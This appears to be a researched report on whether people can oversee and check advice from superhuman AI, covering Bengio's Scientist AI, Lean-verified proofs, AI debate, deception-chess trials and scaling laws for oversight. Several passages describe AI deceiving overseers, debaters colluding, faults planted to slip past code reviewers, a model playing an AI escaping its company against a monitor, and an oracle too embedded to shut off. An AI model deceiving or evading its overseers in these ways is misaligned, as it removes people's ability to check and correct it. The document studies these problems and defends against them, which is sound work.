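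Events have mostly supported Gwern. Language models began as text predictors. LawZero describes three ways to give a predictor goals: surrounding it with software that lets it act, training it to follow instructions, and using reinforcement learning. By 2026 the leading developers were doing all three. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were language models with access to tools.

The pressure is stronger in some settings than in others. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins have remained tools, because biologists want the shape and can take their time. Stockfish acts as an agent when it plays an opponent, but people also use it as an adviser when they analyse their games. Systems are most likely to remain tools where a delay does little harm and people still want to make the choice themselves.

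### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor that never acquires goals, and to put any goals the larger system needs into separate code that people can inspect. LawZero calls this design Scientist AI. Older proposals for oracles were meant to confine a superintelligence that might already have aims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of training that should make such aims very unlikely to arise.

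The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data record most human writing only as claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe. During training, the predictor must find explanations for the claims people make, and the possible explanations always include that the claim is true.

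Users could then ask for the probability that the diamond is in the vault, instead of an answer that a person would approve of. In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claimed that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Bengio and colleagues accept that this does not fully solve the diamond problem, because the network could contain information that never appears in its verbal reasoning.

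Developers must also never adjust the predictor based on what happens after people read its answers. They train it on a fixed dataset and can use later events only to train a later model. Training then never rewards a prediction for making itself come true.

Some questions have more than one answer that would prove correct, because the answer can affect what happens. For example, a forecast of a bank run might cause one, while a forecast of calm might prevent it. Separate code chooses between the possible forecasts by a stated rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. A guardrail also uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

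The safety argument puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Among untrained predictors that score about equally well on the training objective, some share would be dangerous. Let *R* be the largest such share at any score, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The probability is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, it would be at most one in a million.

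Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because causing the harms they consider would require many false assurances, all consistent with one another. They expect *C* to be fairly small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Nobody has measured either number, but their estimate of *C* seems more doubtful. Training changes a large network enormously, and people do not understand the process well enough to rule out that it favours dangerous predictors by accident.

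The argument also does not cover harm from a single wrong answer, honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for sorting text into claims and facts, but they do not provide a finished method. They also concede that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met their main condition. Anyone relying on a Scientist AI would therefore need to inspect how its developers had trained it.

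The design was well funded but largely untested in late 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument in July, proposed experiments to test the assumptions but reported no results. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that would block harmful actions by other companies' models. Bengio told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because dangerous capabilities were arriving sooner than he had expected.

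A guardrail has a narrower task than a general adviser, because it only has to judge whether somebody else's proposed action is too risky. But it must still predict the effects of actions that people may not understand. Scientist AI also faces the pressure that Gwern described. LawZero is already researching ways to extend the predictor into an agent, which its safety argument does not cover.

### Advice that people always follow

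If a council adopts whatever an oracle recommends, the oracle in effect controls the budget. Giving it direct control of the council's bank account would do little more than remove the delay between its recommendations and the spending.

A council could accept 1,000 recommendations in a row from a superhuman AI and still be in control, if it would have refused a bad one. But its record would look the same as that of a council that approved everything without reading it. To tell the two apart, somebody could mix 20 deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones. Catching all 20 would be good evidence that the council was reading carefully, but the test would cover only the kinds of fault that people know how to invent.

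Refusing can also become harder over time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did.

Keeping the decision can leave the council worse off even when nothing goes wrong. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model often does better by letting the expert decide. The table compares the two arrangements for the flood defences, giving the council's average loss under each as a percentage of its average loss if it ignored the oracle and always spent $50 million.

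| Oracle's bias | Informative ranges | Council decides after advice | Oracle decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 | 4% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 3 | 19% | 3% |
| $12.5 million | 2 | 44% | 19% |
| $25 million | none | 100% | 75% |
| $50 million | none | 100% | 300% |

If an oracle with a bias of $5 million made the decision, it would overspend by $5 million every time. The council would do much worse deciding for itself from three vague messages. A council that was sure the bias was small would therefore have a good reason to hand over the decision, even if it had no competitors to keep up with.

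With a bias of $50 million, handing over the decision is three times as bad as ignoring the oracle. A real council would not know which row it was in, and the oracle would have little reason to tell it. Keeping the decision protects the council in the bottom row but gives worse results in the others. In the model, a council that knows the oracle's bias stays safe by disregarding messages that convey nothing, but a real council would have to recognise for itself which advice to refuse.

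## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

People who cannot solve a problem can often recognise the solution. It takes a while to find by hand the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. If all advice from a superhuman system were this easy to check, the capability gap would hardly matter, because people could leave the searching to the system and keep only the answers that passed.

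Other claims are about as hard to check as to come up with. A chess player can see at a glance that a move gives checkmate, but to confirm that a quiet move is the best one, they have to rule out all the others, which is how they would have found it. Advice usually includes both kinds of claim. One successful trial can show that a plan achieves its goal, but not that it has no hidden drawback.

How well people can check advice therefore depends a great deal on what the advice is about.

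| Advice | How people could check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a theorem | Have a program check every step | Whether it is the theorem they wanted |
| A recipe for a stronger glue | Make a batch and pull the joint apart | Faults that take years to appear |
| A reform of the pension system | Adopt it and watch what happens | What would have happened without it |
| An order to evacuate a city within the hour | They have no time to | Whether to obey |

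### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians used to rely on one another to find mistakes in proofs, but some proofs were too much for them to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that after four years a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to have a computer check it, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

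Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, has made this kind of checking far quicker. A person or machine writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. This check doesn't require understanding why the proof works. Lean relieves what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which exists because no researcher can personally verify every result.

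In autumn 2026 AI systems began to produce mathematics faster than people could read it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated one paper's argument and affected two related papers. Lean rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign, so mistakes like this are most likely in results without a Lean version.

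People still have to read those results. A specialist who spent two weeks on each of the 719 manuscripts would need nearly 28 years, and some may be unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

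OpenAI had already had trouble judging its model's work on a much smaller set. In February it tried the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge, and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

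The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, shows how much a machine check can do. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, with no version written for people to read. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

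The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds.

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
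4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the best evidence so far that people can verify a superhuman answer without being able to follow it. One of the checkers needed 28 minutes, Xataka reports, and nobody involved had to be as good at number theory as Claude. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

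Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one computer program to check another is not circular, because Lean's checker follows strict logical rules rather than the statistical methods of an AI model. It adds that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to be present in another written separately. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described one such bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof pass as checked.

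People still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that the claim matches the famous problem. This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and other people had already written it. It was harder for OpenAI's solution, announced in September, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed several checkers while mathematicians still disputed whether it answered the original question. The townspeople who asked an oracle only about their own high street had the same difficulty, without a library of formal statements like Mathlib to check their question against.

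A formal check also doesn't show that a result is new or worth having. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers that the person who keeps a list of Erdős's problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

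### Trying the advice out

People have to test most advice in the world, because it can't be proved like a theorem. Testing works well when it is easy, gives a result soon and does little harm if the advice is bad, as with the medieval householder's air conditioner.

Even then, people may be satisfied too easily. In a 2022 essay about air conditioner ratings, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth pointed out that buyers give good reviews to single-hose portable units. These cool the air in front of them but also blow indoor air out of the house, so warm air leaks in elsewhere. Buyers feel the cool air and don't measure the other rooms. Christiano replied that the loss was smaller than Wentworth thought. They could settle this with a thermometer, but for many products nobody thinks of taking the measurement.

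People can learn little about whether advice was good by waiting to see its results. Suppose an oracle recommends flood defences that are supposed to cut the chance of a flood from 2% a year to 1%, and a town council thinks it equally likely that they work and that they do nothing. The council builds them, and 30 years pass without a flood. The chance of that is 0.99^30, or 74%, if the defences work and 0.98^30, or 55%, if they don't. By Bayes' theorem, the council's confidence that they work should rise from 50% to only 0.74/(0.74 + 0.55), or about 57%. The council would learn faster if many towns built the same defences, but all those towns would then be taking the same risk.

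An adviser that wants to mislead people can also choose which bad advice to offer. Suppose 90% of an adviser's proposals are sound, and a panel of experts accepts 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. A proposal that passes is then about 99% likely to be sound. If the adviser instead picks its faulty proposals for how convincing they look, and the panel accepts 90% of them, a proposal that passes is only about 90% likely to be sound, about the same as without the panel. A checker's record with honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a skilled liar.

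When people have to act before they can check the advice, they can rely only on what they learned earlier, such as how well the adviser answered similar questions when there was time to check. That record is useful evidence if the adviser's mistakes are honest, but much less useful if the adviser is waiting to deceive them when the stakes are high.

### Debate

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let weaker judges supervise systems that outperform them. The best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, who may be a person, picks the winner. One system can win only if the other loses, so each can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

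Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of the numbers.

1. The system that defends a total gives a figure for each half of the list, and the judge confirms that the two figures add up to the total.
2. Its opponent chooses the half whose figure it disputes.
3. The two systems do the same with that half, then with half of that, and so on. After ten halvings, one number is left.
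4. The judge looks at that number in the list and sees who was right about it.

If the total was wrong, at least one of the two halves must also be wrong, and the same is true at every later stage. An honest opponent can therefore always choose a wrong figure, down to the last number. If the total was right, an honest defender gives the right figure every time, whichever half the opponent attacks. The judge does ten additions instead of 1,023. A list of a million numbers would need only twenty halvings.

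Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a much more general result, that a judge watching a debate between two perfect players can correctly decide every problem in a class called PSPACE. This class covers whatever a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took, including many questions about who wins a board game. Without the debate, the same judge can check an answer that comes with a short proof, such as a factorisation. Problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs make up the class NP, which computer scientists believe, but have not proved, is far smaller than PSPACE.

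The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the small question at the end. It also assumes that the two systems compete. If they preferred to help each other, the judge would learn nothing when neither objected. The theorem covers only exact problems, where a large claim breaks cleanly into smaller ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether the truth has a similar advantage in arguments about policy, and they are urgent because AI systems can out-argue champion debaters.

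The assumption about computing power turned out to matter. Suppose a system claims that a 300-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 150 digits each. The system splits its claim into two parts, that the number has no divisor in the lower half of the range up to its square root and that it has none in the upper half. Its opponent can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime without learning where the divisor is. The opponent has to guess which half contains the divisor, and as the range is halved again and again, it would have to guess right about 500 times in a row. Nobody, including the system that made the claim, can find the mistake, so the false claim stands. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described this difficulty in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

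Later theory has dealt with part of this. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a modest amount of computing, even against a dishonest side with enormously more. It applies to questions that people could in principle settle by a long process of judgement with definite steps. In 2025 they addressed obfuscated arguments directly, with a debate in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other puts a probability on each part instead of having to find the false one. The honest side can then win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided the answer to the main question is stable, meaning roughly that tiny changes in those probabilities don't change it much. An argument that fails if any one of its thousand steps fails would not be stable.

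Trials with human judges have mostly used reading comprehension, with judges answering questions about a story that only the debaters can see. In a 2022 experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, two rounds of argument did not help people answer. Longer debates worked better. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two people debate, and 74% after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

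These results are encouraging, but the judges lacked information rather than ability. They could have answered the questions by reading the story, and the debaters could show them passages that the software had confirmed as genuine. A judge with no training in physics would not understand an advanced physics paper even after reading all of it. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider set of questions in 2024, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate consistently did better than a single adviser, but when the judge already had all the information, it was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

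### Chess players with lying advisers

Chess is an easy place to study a gap in ability, because programs that play far better than any person already exist. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed building two kinds of chess oracle, one designed to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player would not know which kind was giving the advice. The second kind would be likely enough that ignoring the advice was better than always following it, so the player could gain only by telling good suggestions from bad.

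Blind trust can be right even when the adviser is probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, a random choice finds it 10% of the time, so it is better to follow an adviser who has more than a 10% chance of being friendly. Somebody who is almost certain to lose a chess game is in much the same position. Miller and colleagues wanted to avoid such cases because they don't test the player's judgement. They suggested having the player choose a move before hearing the advice, and measuring how high the chance of a friendly adviser must be before a sensible player will listen at all.

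They also noted that the honest oracle can't prove its honesty by anything it tells the player, since a hostile oracle could send the same message. The best moves in chess sometimes look bizarre to people, so the honest oracle might have to recommend a weaker move that the player would accept. The player would then lose part of the benefit of a superhuman adviser.

The paper was only a proposal, but a small group later tried something similar with human advisers. In *Deception Chess* (2023), a player called Alex, rated roughly 800 to 900, played a chess program whose rating the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three people rated up to about 1600 advised him over a chat server. He knew that two of them were lying, but not which two.

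Alex won. He mostly ignored the question of who was honest and judged each suggested move by whether it would improve his position. He reported that this was much easier than finding moves himself, and that he played better than he would have alone. After two and a half hours of advice, he put 70% on one of the liars being the honest adviser, which was further from the truth than the one-in-three chance each of the three had before the game.

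At one point the honest adviser backed a strong-looking queen move, and a liar invented a warning that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed the liar and played a quieter move. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real, so the liar had saved him from a serious mistake. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a pawn move that would have led to a simple win, but everyone was too suspicious of it to agree.

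This was one game, and the opponent gave material away for nothing. One liar spent most of the game giving good advice to earn trust, then ran out of time to exploit it. The organiser took the result as mildly hopeful but doubted that it would hold for a larger gap in skill. The second and last game of the series supports that doubt. A newcomer to chess, whose advisers had ratings of about 1900, lost after taking a liar's advice when time was short. Two games can't establish much, though the first does show that picking good advice and picking an honest adviser are separate skills.

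*Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2024) describes a larger experiment in which no adviser lied. The researchers recruited 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. Each player judged how far ahead one side was in 20 positions, choosing from four answers each time, then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, assessed 75% of the positions correctly. The other, a casual player, assessed 15% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

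| Players | Right before advice | After the master's advice | After the casual player's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half | 41.8% | 50.8% | 38.4% |
| Lower-rated half | 31.2% | 42.5% | 26.1% |

Both groups would have scored 75% on the master's positions by copying him. When they knew who he was and disagreed with him, the weaker players still kept their own answer 47% of the time and the stronger players 53%. When the players knew only that the advice was equally likely to come from either adviser, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. The two advisers were right 45% of the time on average, so a player who always copied an unknown adviser would have done slightly better than the stronger group did alone.

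The advisers gave only an answer, with no reasons, and the players had four minutes to reconsider ten positions. Alex could discuss the moves with his advisers, within a limit of three hours for the whole game, which may be why he did better at sorting their suggestions. The stakes in Lebanon were also small, at $10 for one answer picked at random. Still, these tournament players were judging a kind of question they meet in every game, and they could not tell from an adviser's answers that he was several hundred points better than most of them. In this experiment, people lost most of the value of the advice by trusting it too little, although the usual worry about superhuman advice is that people will trust it too much.

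### Oversight at a gap of 400 points

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. They had AI models of different strengths play each other in four games, with one side as overseer and the other trying to defeat the oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly against them. In debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has planted in a program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, another plays a monitor trying to stop it, and a third decides what happens.

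Engels and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as opponent, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap in general rating means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

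At this gap, the judge in debate gained almost nothing from the arguments. The figure for debate is much higher than those for the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while an overseer who played the other games at random would almost never win.

The trends within the games are a little more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Mafia, players' skill at detecting the hidden opponent rose faster with general ability than their skill at deceiving. In Backdoor Code, deception improved faster than detection, but mostly because stronger models were more likely to plant a fault that worked at all.

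The estimates are not for a single contest across the whole gap. They allow for a chain, in which people trust one system to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. With *n* steps, all of them must succeed, so the total chance is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each *p* comes from the Elo formula. More steps make each one easier but add another chance to fail. Suppose the last system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and has an advantage of 300 points in the oversight game, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. Two steps leave a disadvantage of only 50 points in each, so each succeeds 43% of the time and both together 18%. With three steps the overseer has a slight advantage every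 time, but the total falls back to 16%. In this case, no number of steps makes oversight likely to succeed.

The method gives a large improvement only where the game already favours the overseer when both sides are equally able. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight to give the overseer that advantage. They also note that the risk of failure builds up if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. A process that works 90% of the time is more likely than not to have failed at least once by its seventh use.

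These percentages depend on several assumptions that may not hold. The model treats the steps as independent and extends straight lines fitted to the data to systems stronger than any tested. Chatbot Arena scores reflect what people like as well as ability. The AI models played their roles because they were instructed to, and no humans acted as overseers. The AI models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence that success falls as the gap widens than of how far it has fallen for current systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites the work but tests a different method, in which a group of weaker overseers can make a stronger agent fall back on a cautious default. That method kept violations close to the rate set in advance.

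### Advice on making AI safe

People would most like a capable AI system to advise them on how to make later systems safe. OpenAI adopted a plan to get such advice in 2022, arguing that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea the same year in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that people cannot inspect a superhuman system's output and tell whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world people only partly understand. He also claimed that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it, so a system able to solve the problem would have to be trustworthy already. In his view, training makes this worse, because a system rewarded for convincing people will get better at convincing them whether or not its research is sound.

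Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In his experience of research and development, verifying work is far easier than producing it in virtually every field, and he saw no reason for alignment to be an exception. He also thought useful help could come before superintelligence, from systems not much better than people. People could still check those systems' research, and the results could make the next systems easier to check.

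Both have a point, because some alignment research is easier to test than the rest. If an AI system finds a question that makes a model lie, people can ask the model that question and see whether it lies. If it proposes a tool for detecting hidden goals, they can train a model with a goal they chose and see whether the tool detects it. Christiano is surely right about work like this. But people cannot easily test the claim that a training method will give a superintelligence the goals its makers intended, since the only full test is to build one. A formal proof would remove the need for that test, but it would require a precise statement of what counts as safe, and no one has a vetted definition of safety comparable to the line in Mathlib that defines the Riemann hypothesis.

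The history of the field is also some evidence against Christiano's view. He and Yudkowsky have both worked on alignment for more than a decade and still disagree about which approaches are any good. If alignment ideas were easy to evaluate, people who know the subject that well would probably have settled more of it. Christiano could reply that they disagree about broad research directions, and that particular results are much easier to assess.

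There is still little evidence on how well AI systems do open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

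It is discouraging that the agents' research fell short, but slightly encouraging that people noticed. However, there were only two cases, and the judges had worked on the same questions themselves, so they were about as well placed as anyone could be to check the work. People who ask an AI system how to align its successors will not already have the answer. The agents also had no known reason to pass off bad work as good, so these cases give little evidence of whether the same experts would catch a flaw that a more capable system tried to hide.
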